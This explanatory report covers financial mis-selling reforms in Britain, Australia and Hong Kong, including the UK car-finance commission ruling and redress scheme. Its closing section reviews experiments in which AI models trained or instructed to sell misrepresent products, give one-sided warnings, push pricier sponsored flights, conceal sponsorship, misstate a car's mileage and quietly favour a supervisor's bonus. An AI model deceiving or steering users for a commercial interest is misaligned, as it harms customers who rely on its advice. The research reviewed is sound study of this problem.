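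When Indian insurance agents had to disclose the commission on one product, they switched to selling products the rule didn't cover. Disclosure changed what they sold without improving their advice.

### The conditions for disclosure to work

A risk disclosure is useful to a customer if it gives her one or two facts she can apply to herself before she commits. Even a borrower in a hurry can tell whether "This policy will not pay you if you are self-employed" matters to her, but she can't judge her own risk from a statement that break costs may be substantial. No wording would have made a minibond as easy to judge as the self-employment exclusion, so regulators have to deal with such products in other ways, such as restricting who may buy them.

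The customer also needs to be able to refuse without embarrassment. A disclosure that reaches her at home a few days before the sale is more likely to protect her than one she has to read in front of the seller.

Disclosing a commission protects the customer only under stricter conditions. Experienced buyers who deal with the same kind of seller repeatedly, such as institutional investors, may learn how much to discount the advice, according to Cain, but someone buying a pension once in her life will not. For her, disclosure helps mainly when it changes what the seller does. For that to happen, he must be free to give up the commission, he must gain customers by doing so, and the rule must cover every product he might sell instead. If any of these conditions is missing, the customer has to correct for a bias she cannot measure, and Sah's advice to remove the commission is safer.

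## Which reforms changed sales behaviour, and did the problem return?

Sah advised removing commissions rather than disclosing them, and by 2014 Britain and the Netherlands had both removed them from investment advice. British car dealers could still earn more by charging a borrower a higher interest rate.

### Banning commission on advice

In 2013, a reform called the Retail Distribution Review barred British advisers from taking commission from providers for recommending investments. Advisers had to agree a charge with the client instead. A Dutch ban on commission also covered mortgages and many kinds of insurance.

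A ban on commission removes an adviser's reason to prefer the fund that pays him most, but he may still have a reason to recommend buying something. If he charges 3 per cent of whatever the client invests, he earns nothing by telling her to pay off her credit card instead.

A ban also makes the price of advice visible, which puts some people off. If good advice costs £1,000, a client with £200,000 to invest pays half of one per cent, but a client with £8,000 pays an eighth of her savings and will probably do without. Several large British banks stopped advising customers with modest savings around the time of the ban, though they were also dealing with recent fines and compensation bills. A customer who would have bought an overpriced fund is better off without the adviser, but one who leaves her pension savings in cash for 20 years for lack of advice is not.

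Fund charges fell in Britain after the ban on commission. They also fell in the United States, where commission remained legal, so the ban can explain only part of the fall in Britain.

### What became of Hayne's recommendations

Australia had already banned conflicted remuneration, and Hayne wanted to close the gaps in the ban. Governments accepted most of his proposals on financial advice but few of those on mortgages and life insurance.

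| What Hayne proposed | Position by 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| End grandfathered commissions | Enacted; they ended in January 2021 |
| Make clients renew ongoing advice fees every year | Enacted in 2021 |
| Delay the sale of insurance sold alongside another product | Enacted in 2020 and in force since October 2021, with exemptions |
| Limit the use of financial measures in long-term bonuses | Diluted; firms must give real weight to other measures, but there is no fixed limit |
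| Lower life insurance commissions, eventually to zero | Not adopted; the existing caps stayed |
| Make borrowers, not lenders, pay mortgage brokers | Dropped; brokers have a duty to act in the borrower's best interests instead |

The government dropped the mortgage proposal because it reasonably feared that borrowers would refuse to pay a broker and go straight to one of the big banks, which would weaken competition. Instead, it added a duty but left commissions in place, so a broker paid a percentage of the loan still earns more if the customer borrows more. Hayne had criticised the same combination in the 2013 reforms.

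Hayne did not propose banning groups from both making products and advising on them. According to *Fiduciary duties in the financial sector* (Black, 2024), a speech by a judge of the New South Wales Supreme Court, several of the larger banks have left that business anyway. Some had begun to leave before Hayne reported, so his inquiry may only have sped up their exit. Other countries have not made advisers independent of product providers either.

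Black thought the most promising change might be a 2019 law on the design and distribution of products. It requires a firm to define the customers a product is meant for and to take reasonable steps to sell it to them. Hong Kong's legislators wanted something similar. Such a rule is attractive because the firm has to decide who a product is for before any salesperson meets a customer. Black also warned that sophisticated laws do not produce compliance by themselves, and that an exception, such as the one for grandfathered commissions, can be enough to cause non-compliance.

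### Changing the conversation in Hong Kong

Hong Kong changed how investments are sold but left sales pay largely alone. Banks have had to record face-to-face sales of investments since 2009, and issuers must provide a short statement of key facts. Buyers of many complex products can cancel within a few days, and some older or inexperienced customers must wait before they can commit.

The minibond complaints were hard to settle because a signed form could not show what the clerk had said, and recording sales conversations fixes that. It also raises the chance of catching a clerk who leaves out a risk, but only if someone listens to the recordings. The city's bank supervisor had relied on managers to supervise their own staff, and the Legislative Council blamed this arrangement for the supervisor's failure to notice the mis-selling earlier.

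A cooling-off period helps a customer who felt pressured into buying and later changes her mind. It would have done little for a depositor who thought she had renewed her savings, because nothing happened in the first few days to show her the mistake.

The legislature also closed a gap in the disclosure rules. About 6,000 people had bought some HK$6.2 billion of Lehman products, or about HK$1 million each, through private placements, whose documents did not need authorisation from the Securities and Futures Commission. In May 2011 the legislature passed a law moving structured products out of the prospectus regime, which had been designed for shares and ordinary bonds. The Commission could then make rules about how a product was built as well as what its documents disclosed. It had proposed this change in September 2006, two years before Lehman failed, but had planned to pursue it as part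 of a longer rewrite of company law.

### Making firms and managers pay

Redress recovers some of what a firm gained, usually years later. It probably deters less than its size suggests, because the managers who approved the product may have left by then. Securing redress can also mean giving up punishment, as when Hong Kong's regulators dropped disciplinary action to get the minibond settlement. The Legislative Council recommended that in future a regulator should be able to order compensation and still discipline the bank.

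Britain and Australia have tried to make named people responsible. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in that area, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia began a similar regime for its largest banks in 2018, and Hayne recommended extending it. A broader version has applied to banks since 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since 2025.

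These regimes should make it harder for an executive to claim that nobody was in charge of a product, as ANZ did to explain its errors. They do not cover salespeople at a separate company. In the car loan market, the person who set the price worked for the dealer and did not report to the lender's managers.

### The dealer's choice of interest rate

Most British buyers pay for a car on credit. The dealer usually arranges the credit as a broker, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. The borrower has come for a car, so the finance may be secondary for her, as insurance was for people who went to a bank for a loan.

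The FCA's *Our work on motor finance* (2019) describes four main ways of paying the dealer. The simplest is a flat fee for each agreement. Under scaled commission, the fee varies with features such as the type of credit. The other two gave the dealer discretion over the borrower's interest rate. In one, the lender set a minimum rate, and the dealer could charge more and keep a share of the extra interest. In the other, the lender set a maximum rate, and the dealer earned less for charging below it.

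A hypothetical borrower needs £10,000 over four years. The lender's minimum interest rate is 5 per cent, and the dealer keeps half of any interest charged above that rate.

| Rate the dealer chooses | Interest the borrower pays | Dealer's commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | £1,054 | £0 |
| 7% | £1,494 | £220 |
| 9% | £1,945 | £445 |

The lender would have accepted the borrower at 5 per cent, so the extra £891 she pays at 9 per cent doesn't reflect her risk of default. A commission on PPI at least paid for selling an additional product, but here the dealer earned more by making the same loan more expensive.

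The FCA collected about 1,000 agreements made between January 2017 and July 2018 by 20 lenders, which had about 60 per cent of the market. It compared the amount the dealer earned with the interest the customer paid, allowing for differences in credit score, age, income, loan size, loan length and other factors. In a typical £10,000 agreement where the dealer discounted from a maximum rate, a fairly high commission was associated with about £1,100 more interest over four years than a fairly low one, an increase of half. The FCA found no such link where dealers earned flat fees.

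Under flat fees, borrowers with better credit scores got lower rates. Where dealers worked down from a maximum rate, the FCA found almost no relationship between credit score and rate. It also found that this arrangement carried no less risk of harm than working up from a minimum, although dealers and lenders had sometimes claimed it was safer for customers.

It estimated that 560,000 customers of these lenders could be paying £300 million a year more than they would under flat fees, or about £540 each. The total depends on the sample being representative of each lender's loans. Borrowers were not randomly assigned to commission models, and flat fees were most common among the riskiest borrowers, so the comparison relies heavily on statistical adjustments. Those adjustments covered the most obvious alternative explanations, though, and because several pay schemes operated in the same market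 at the same time, the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of pay than anything available for minibonds or hedges.

### What borrowers were told

Dealers had to tell customers that a commission existed if it could affect the dealer's impartiality or the customer's decision, but they had to reveal the amount only if the customer asked. A borrower told that the dealer "may receive a commission" would not have guessed that the dealer had chosen her interest rate, so she would not have known she could ask him to lower it.

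Even this limited disclosure was often missing. The FCA sent mystery shoppers to dealers (122, according to the dealers' trade body, the NFDA) and saw no clear evidence that the dealers were complying with the rules on commission. The shoppers did not complete their purchases, so some dealers may have disclosed commission later, when the customer had less time to think about it.

Lenders were supposed to take reasonable steps to make sure dealers followed the rules. Some relied on a contract clause, and others assumed that FCA-authorised dealers would comply because the FCA would be checking.

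This happened while PPI redress was running into billions and after the Supreme Court had ruled for Mrs Plevin on hidden commission in 2014. Some of the big car lenders belonged to banks, which had been subject to the Senior Managers Regime since 2016. So the problem had persisted rather than returned, because lenders and regulators had dealt with one product while a similar payment continued on another.

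In October 2019, the FCA proposed a ban on discretionary commission in *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure* (2019). *FCA Takes Action to Protect Motor Finance Consumers* (Smith O'Connell, 2019), written for a claims company, reported that the FCA expected the ban to save customers £165 million a year. That figure is a forecast, and it is well below the £300 million estimate of harm. The ban took effect in January 2021, according to Reclaim247's *FCA Confirms Ban on Motor Finance Discretionary Commission; Effective January 2021*, and most of the largest brokers and lenders had supported it.

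The ban removed dealers' reason to raise the interest rate, but they could still earn a large fee for sending a customer to one lender rather than another. Similarly, a ban on sales bonuses does not remove the bank's own profit from a sale. The Consumer Duty has covered new agreements since July 2023, but most of the loans now in dispute were made before then.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for three sets of borrowers whose car dealers had taken commission without properly disclosing it. It treated the payments as bribes, or as secret profits made by someone who owed the customer loyalty. On that reasoning, borrowers could recover almost any undisclosed commission on a car loan.

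On 1 August 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned most of this in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). It explained that a payment counts as a bribe in civil law only if the recipient is a fiduciary, meaning someone who has undertaken to serve another person and put his own interests aside. A car dealer has given no such undertaking, because he is plainly trying to sell a car and the loan is part of closing the sale. In the judges' view, a dealer who offers to find the best deal is not offering to act altruistically. The law even treats him as the lender's agent in the negotiations.

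The ruling makes sense as a reading of the law on loyalty, but it rests partly on what a reasonable onlooker would notice. An onlooker can see that the dealer wants to sell a car, but not that the dealer also gains by raising the interest rate.

One borrower, Mr Johnson, won because his relationship with the lender was unfair, the same ground that had helped Mrs Plevin. The judges said that failing to disclose a commission does not always make a relationship unfair, but three things counted towards unfairness in his case.

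- The commission was 55 per cent of everything he paid for the credit, and a quarter of the sum he borrowed.
- The lender, FirstRand, had a right of first refusal on the dealer's customers. The paperwork concealed this and gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a "select panel of lenders".
- He had not read the documents, which counted against him, though not heavily. He was commercially unsophisticated, the important statements were not prominent, and the judges doubted that a lender could reasonably expect such a customer to read and understand the detail.

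He got the commission back, with interest, even though he had not read the documents. By contrast, when small firms sued over hedges, a signature on a standard form was often enough to defeat the claim.

### The compensation scheme

In March 2026 the FCA announced an industry-wide scheme for loans made between April 2007 and 1 November 2024. According to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), a borrower qualifies if nobody told her clearly about at least one of these:

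- The dealer could set her interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39 per cent of the total cost of the credit and 10 per cent of the loan.
- The dealer worked with only one lender or gave one lender first refusal, unless the link was obvious, for example because the lender and the dealer shared a car maker's name.

There are exceptions for very small commissions, interest-free loans and cases where the lender can prove that the borrower lost nothing.

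Most people would get the average of the commission and their estimated loss. For loans since April 2014, the estimate assumes a fair interest rate would have been 17 per cent lower than the one they paid. At that rate, the invented borrower would have paid about 7.5 per cent instead of 9 per cent and saved £346. She would get the average of that and the £445 commission, which is just under £400, plus interest. That is less than half of the £891 she would have saved at the lender's minimum rate, though a dealer without discretion would probably not have charged the minimum. Borrowers in the most extreme cases, with a commission like Mr Johnson's and another unfair feature, would get the whole commission.

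The FCA expected an average payment of about £830 on 12.1 million agreements. If three quarters of those eligible claim, compensation would total £7.5 billion. Running costs would bring the total to £9.1 billion, down from £11 billion in the original proposal, according to the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026). Lenders must calculate and pay the compensation, and dealers must supply records. A dealer who raised the rate pays nothing unless the lender can recover the money from them.

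By late November 2026 the scheme had paid nobody. The finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole had challenged it, as had the group Consumer Voice, which thinks its compensation is too low. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July, so lenders do not yet have to calculate or pay compensation, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026). They must still gather the data and tell most complainants who are owed nothing that they will not be paid. The hearing should run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026).

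Consumer Voice's main complaint is that the interest on the compensation is too low. The scheme pays one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate, with a minimum of 3 per cent, and the group says most borrowers were paying more than that on other loans. LBC's *FCA accused of prioritising lenders over consumers in car finance redress scheme* reports the group's claim that the FCA rejected a higher rate largely to spare lenders the cost. According to the court filing, a former FCA chief economist on the panel that reviewed the costs and benefits had also objected that lower cost was not an adequate reason to prefer a scheme meant to protect consumers. The FCA replies that its scheme is the fastest and fairest available, and it has questioned who is paying for the group's case. Consumer Voice says it has no commercial interest in the outcome.

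On 26 November, a day before two of the challengers were due to file expert evidence, the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when it built its formula. The effect is less than £10 per agreement on average, according to LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors*. The 17 per cent figure may move by one or two points, according to Auto Express' *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers*. For the invented borrower, each point would be worth about £10. Barclays had started making its own offers to some customers earlier in the month, and the FCA asked it to pause.

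If the Tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027. If the Tribunal strikes it down, the FCA may consult on a new one, which could delay payment until 2028 or later, or it may leave lenders to deal with each complaint separately. A borrower who took out one of the earliest loans could then wait more than 20 years for compensation.

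## Do AI systems set up to sell or to hold attention warn users less?

A car dealer earned money by raising a borrower's interest rate. An AI system earns nothing from a sale, but the business behind it does, and that business can give the system a sales goal in two ways.

Most of the systems that researchers have tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them on vast quantities of text, then on examples of good answers. If a developer picks those examples by what sold, or by what users liked, that goal becomes part of the model. A business that puts a model on its website can also set a goal through a system prompt, instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that customers do not normally see. A shop might use it to tell the model to favour certain products.

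Anyone who obtains a system prompt can read the sales goal in it. Training can produce similar behavior without a written instruction, and the developer may not have intended it.

### Training on what sells

A model might write two advertisements for the same portable charger, only one of which warns that the charger takes nine hours to refill. If buyers prefer the one without the warning and the developer trains the model on that version, the model becomes a little less likely to mention such drawbacks. A clerk on commission can work out how much a warning would cost him, but the model can learn to leave warnings out without any such calculation, because training reinforces whatever sold.

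In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of training on two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronic goods and were told to stay true to the product description. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 shoppers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose between them.

El and Zou trained one version of each model only on the pitches that most shoppers had preferred, and another version to predict the shoppers' comments as well. They tested the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o check every pitch for deceptive or unfair practices.

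| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on choices alone and the deception figure from Llama trained on choices and comments. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand.

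The evidence for even that small rise is weak. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two checks, it flagged 26 of the 1,024 both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other check, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after.

The evidence is stronger when El and Zou described the shoppers by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography. Llama's misrepresentation rate then rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent after training on choices and comments, and it was higher in every check. Across both kinds of shopper description, the average rate rose for each model under each training method, although several of the increases were within the normal variation between checks. Qwen's rate rose even where its sales barely did, so a developer could end up with a more dishonest model and little extra revenue.

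Training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated shoppers. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people, who did not have to buy anything. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

El and Zou's published example of misrepresentation is a sales pitch for a watch case. The untrained model didn't mention the material, but one trained version advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. This resembles a salesman making a false statement more than one staying silent about a risk. Many product descriptions on a shopping site mention few drawbacks, so the experiment is a weak test of whether sales training suppresses warnings.

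### Training on what people like

El and Zou ran a similar experiment with social media posts. The models wrote posts about news articles, aiming for as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts, and simulated users chose which post they would like. GPT-4o checked the posts for figures that were not in the articles. For example, one trained model put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

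The results depended on the model. Qwen trained on choices and comments won 57.5 per cent of its contests, and the share of its posts with unsupported figures rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The Qwen increase is the 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation that El and Zou report for social media. It is the worst of four results, two of which were improvements.

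They also checked for posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour. These became more common when the simulated users had biographies, but slightly less common on average when the users had only demographic profiles. In this experiment, training for likes did not reliably make posts less truthful or less safe.

Likes are also a poor measure of attention. A company that wants to hold users' attention cares how long they stay and whether they come back, and El and Zou measured neither. A system rewarded for users' approval does have a reason to avoid unwelcome warnings, as did the Indian insurance agents who went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) reports that earlier research found language models flatter users and lean towards their stated views. That makes the worry plausible, but it does not show how much training on approval adds to this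 tendency.

El and Zou suggest that real users might be a better check than simulated ones, because they have knowledge from outside the conversation and can penalize made-up claims. This would help with a false death toll, but much less with an unmentioned exclusion in an insurance policy, because most customers do not know about such exclusions.

### Telling a chatbot to sell books

The best evidence on instructions comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment in which 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown and treated them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

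| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

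Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had only a modest effect, so the large effect came from the instruction to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly.

To analyse how the chatbots had persuaded readers, Salvi and colleagues used three other models to label the descriptions. The persuading chatbots used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for others, and more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes. They also attached caveats, warnings or discouraging remarks to rival books much more often than to sponsored ones, a gap of 55 percentage points. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so differences in quality cannot explain the gap.

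The chatbots therefore kept warning people, but their warnings depended on which book was sponsored. A warning about a rival product helps the sale, so a seller can sound cautious without losing sales. Selective warnings may be harder to notice than silence, because a customer who hears several caveats might reasonably think she is getting a balanced account.

The one-sided warnings may also have mattered more than the praise. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged more heavily about its rivals, and also when it described them flatly. But the researchers did not control when the models used each technique, so this is a correlation. A reader's existing interest in the sponsored book might have led the model to be lukewarm about the others.

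The models rarely contradicted the catalogue, and did so only about three percentage points more often for sponsored books. But claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as how well critics had received a book, were 43 points more common for sponsored books. So the models "rarely invented facts" only in the sense that few of their statements were provably wrong.

Other models have gone further in other settings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, with permissive instructions and a strong incentive to sell, sells a used car to a scripted buyer. When the buyer asked about mileage, the model gave the listing's figure of 90,000 kilometres, although the true figure in the test record was 150,000. Asked about accidents, it described two minor collisions as "very minor cosmetic bumps" and praised the repainting. This single transcript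 shows that such a reply is possible but not how common it is.

### Did the book buyers regret it?

Salvi and colleagues measured regret only indirectly, by offering participants a choice between keeping the book and taking one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people the chatbot had steered seemed to value their books as much as everyone else did.

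This is less reassuring than it looks. About two thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book, though the titles in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that most weren't very attached to the book they chose. The offer also tests only whether people prefer the book to a dollar, not whether they prefer it to the one they would otherwise have picked. A reader whom the chatbot moved from a novel she would have loved to one she would quite like might still keep the second rather than take the dollar.

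The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Among people who had used the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

The labels had little effect on which books people chose. People who read a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" beside the sponsored books still chose them 55.5 per cent of the time, and the difference from the unlabelled chatbot could easily be due to chance. Like the students in the coin-jar experiment, they didn't correct enough for a bias they had been told about. Some chatbots presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality.

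A bad ebook costs a few dollars and wastes an evening, and the reader soon finds out that it is bad. Salvi and colleagues say they do not know whether the results apply to financial products. Buyers of a pension or an insurance policy would probably take more care, but they would also find it harder to judge what the chatbot had left out.

### The dearer flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 models with a milder cue than the booksellers' explicit order to persuade (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026). Each model played a travel assistant for a website that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could see two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

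Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on twelve models, including two from the original. The ten freely available models recommended the more expensive flight in 47 per cent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on which judge classifies the answers. Both teams used GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues gave the same answers from the ten models to two other judges, the average rose to 65 per cent with one and 71 per cent with the other. In an early version of their test, the average was 4.7 per cent because the judging model used up its word allowance before reaching a verdict. The effect appeared with all three working judges, but none of the percentages is exact.

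Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent of the ticket price changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight by no more than seven percentage points. The customer's wealth mattered much more. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15 per cent of trials when the customer had $500, and in about 90 per cent when the customer had $200,000. A rich traveller can afford the more expensive ticket, but gains nothing from it if the schedules are similar.

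In another test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it. The ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42 per cent of trials. GPT-4o, one of the judges, found that they did not make the sponsorship clear in 72 per cent of those cases, but the judges disagreed widely about what counted as concealment.

### A request for a table

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the customer's message. The most effective was a request for the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

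| Addition to the customer's message | Ten freely available models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

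The figures are the share of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight. The paper's title mostly credits the table, but the request also told the model how to choose, and that rule alone nearly eliminated the effect. Price is an obvious rule for choosing between flights with similar schedules, but a customer comparing insurance policies could not safely ask for the cheapest, because it might exclude an illness she already has.

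The customer's instruction worked better than the one the website's owner could add to the system prompt. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26 per cent of trials, down from 45 per cent. But customers have to suspect a bias before they try to correct it, and few of the book buyers noticed one.

Maier and colleagues argue for their exception for harmful products but did not test it. In their experiment, a system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models named such a loan or lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try the table request here, but they argue that it would not help because someone who needs money at once is in no position to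 shop around.

Their method probably also overstates the harm. A keyword search counted any reply containing "payday loan" as promotion, so it would have included replies that told the user to avoid payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to support so precise a figure. They also did not measure whether the models explained the cost of the loans, so the test shows that nearly every reply mentioned payday lending, but not how many included a warning.

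### Choosing the question

A seller can mislead a customer without making any claim about a product. A clerk selling payment protection insurance could do this by not asking whether the borrower was self-employed. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a small artificial test of whether a shopping assistant could do the same.

In one of his examples, a shopper chooses between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. One pair is much more comfortable, and the other is much better on a third feature, which she cares about most. A sponsor wants to sell the comfortable pair, so the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers comfort. A second program, which knows nothing about the sponsor, then recommends the comfortable pair, and she ends up with the wrong headphones although nobody has told her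 anything false.

Li ran 40 such cases with a simulated shopper who always answered honestly. When the questioning model asked neutral questions, the shopper got the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases. Nothing changed when Li told the model that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should stay helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the shopper got the sponsored product in 70 per cent of cases. Compared with neutral questions, this instruction made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

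The harm came from an order to mislead, and the mild commercial hint had no effect, so this is not evidence that shopping assistants mislead people without being told to. The products were also simplified, each with only three scores and a price. Li's more useful result is that a judging model read 20 of the slanted conversations and found the final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers every time. It noticed the problem only when it assessed whether the question put to the shopper had covered the real trade-off.

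### Interests that nobody told the model to serve

A business might worry more about a model that favours whoever it works for without being told to than about its own instructions. So and Imas tested this with a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual operating income reached $9.8 million. They asked eight models how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. In some trials, the company was set to narrowly miss the target, and cutting the spending would secure the bonus.

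Every model had instructions to be objective. The system prompts differed only in whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at risk, the recommended cuts, as a share of the budget, were 8.1 percentage points larger for models that reported to the chief executive, 3.5 points larger for those that reported to the board and 4.3 points larger for those that reported to the auditor.

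All three groups responded to the threatened target, so the reporting line accounts for only part of the effect. The 3.8-point gap between the chief executive's models and the auditor's falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference is clearer between the chief executive's models and the other two groups combined. A follow-up on four models found an 8-point gap between a bonus for the model's own supervisor and a bonus for another executive.

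Five of the eight models responded significantly when they reported to the chief executive, and three did not. After a pilot, So and Imas chose these eight to include both kinds, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common the response is among AI models in general. Several of the eight were already old or small when they were tested in April 2026.

The experiment involved no customers or sales, but a model that favours decisions that earn its supervisor a bonus might do the same for a sales manager. In one published example, the model worked out in its notes that a cut would secure the bonus, and wrote that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then recommended the cut for other reasons and did not mention the bonus to the chief executive. A customer given such an explanation could not tell that a conflict of interest existed.

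Pressure to make money does not always have a visible effect. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which models ran competing vending machines for a year. The models were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged honesty. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the 2,583 emails between competitors as threats, collusion, manipulation or false statements of fact. False statements were by far the most common.

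The researchers did not find the increase in dishonesty among sellers with falling revenue that one would expect if commercial pressure were the cause. Their estimate is very imprecise, though, and is compatible with the odds of a misleading email more than doubling or falling by two thirds. Sellers who were short of stock did send more misleading emails, with odds about 1.6 times as high, but this result weakened when models from other companies classified the emails.

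These emails went to rival sellers, not to customers, who have less information and less reason to be suspicious. Many of the false statements may have been mistakes, since most concerned past payments or deliveries and the models seldom checked their records before writing. The experiment therefore weakens the simple claim that a model under financial strain will start to deceive people, but it does not test whether such a model would hide a risk from a buyer.

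### Financial advice

Even without a sales goal, models have weaknesses that would affect a bank's customers if the bank used them to give advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models acting as investment advisers based their recommendations mainly on the client's stated tolerance for risk. The client's other circumstances, such as savings, how soon the money would be needed and how easily the client could get at it, had little effect.

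Alan, the retired man whose case went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, had an "adventurous" grade and could not replace what he lost. A model that follows the grade would repeat that firm's mistake, even without earning commission. Other researchers have seen the same pattern in models and consider it broadly appropriate, because standard investment theory starts from the client's attitude to risk. But British advisers must also consider what the client can afford to lose, and by that standard the advice is inadequate. The test required a recommendation in one go, and a model that questioned the client first might do better.

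Models can also send people to the wrong adviser. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the American advisory firms that models recommended against the official register, where firms must report criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and similar matters. When the models answered from memory, 39.4 per cent of the recommended firms that the researchers could match to the register had reported at least one such matter, compared with 5.1 per cent of all firms on the register.

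Part of that gap exists because models favour large firms, which have more employees who can get into trouble. Among firms with more than 100 staff, the gap was still large, at 64.0 against 22.6 per cent. When the models could search the web, the pattern reversed and they avoided firms with a record. Nobody had paid for these recommendations, so a bad one does not prove a sales motive.

A direct test of the question would give a model the exclusions in a payment protection policy, with and without an instruction to sell, and count how often it told a self-employed customer that she could not claim for lost work. None of these experiments does that. The payday loan test comes closest, but it has no comparison group without the instruction and does not count warnings.

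### Who the buyers were

Simulated or scripted customers made most of the choices in this research. They are cheap, and researchers know exactly what they want, which is how Li could tell that his shopper had ended up with the wrong headphones. But they do not lose money, come back to complain or tell their friends. El and Zou's 38 volunteers agreed with the simulated shoppers about which pitches were attractive. That is some reassurance that simulated shoppers respond to pitches as people do, but it does not show whether the pitches would harm real customers.

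*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised trial, with real shoppers on working websites, of an AI sales agent that its developers had trained on commercial conversations. The researchers treated honesty and customer welfare as outcomes equal in importance to revenue. The agent identified itself as AI and was instructed not to invent discounts, reviews, shortages or deadlines. The researchers labelled each of its messages for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, forbidden tactics, and failures to disclose that it was an AI or to hand over to a person when asked.

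Those labels cover only things the agent said or requests it ignored, not drawbacks it knew about and did not mention. On financial advisory sites, the agent made no product recommendations.

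## Which lessons from bank sales staff carry over to AI agents?

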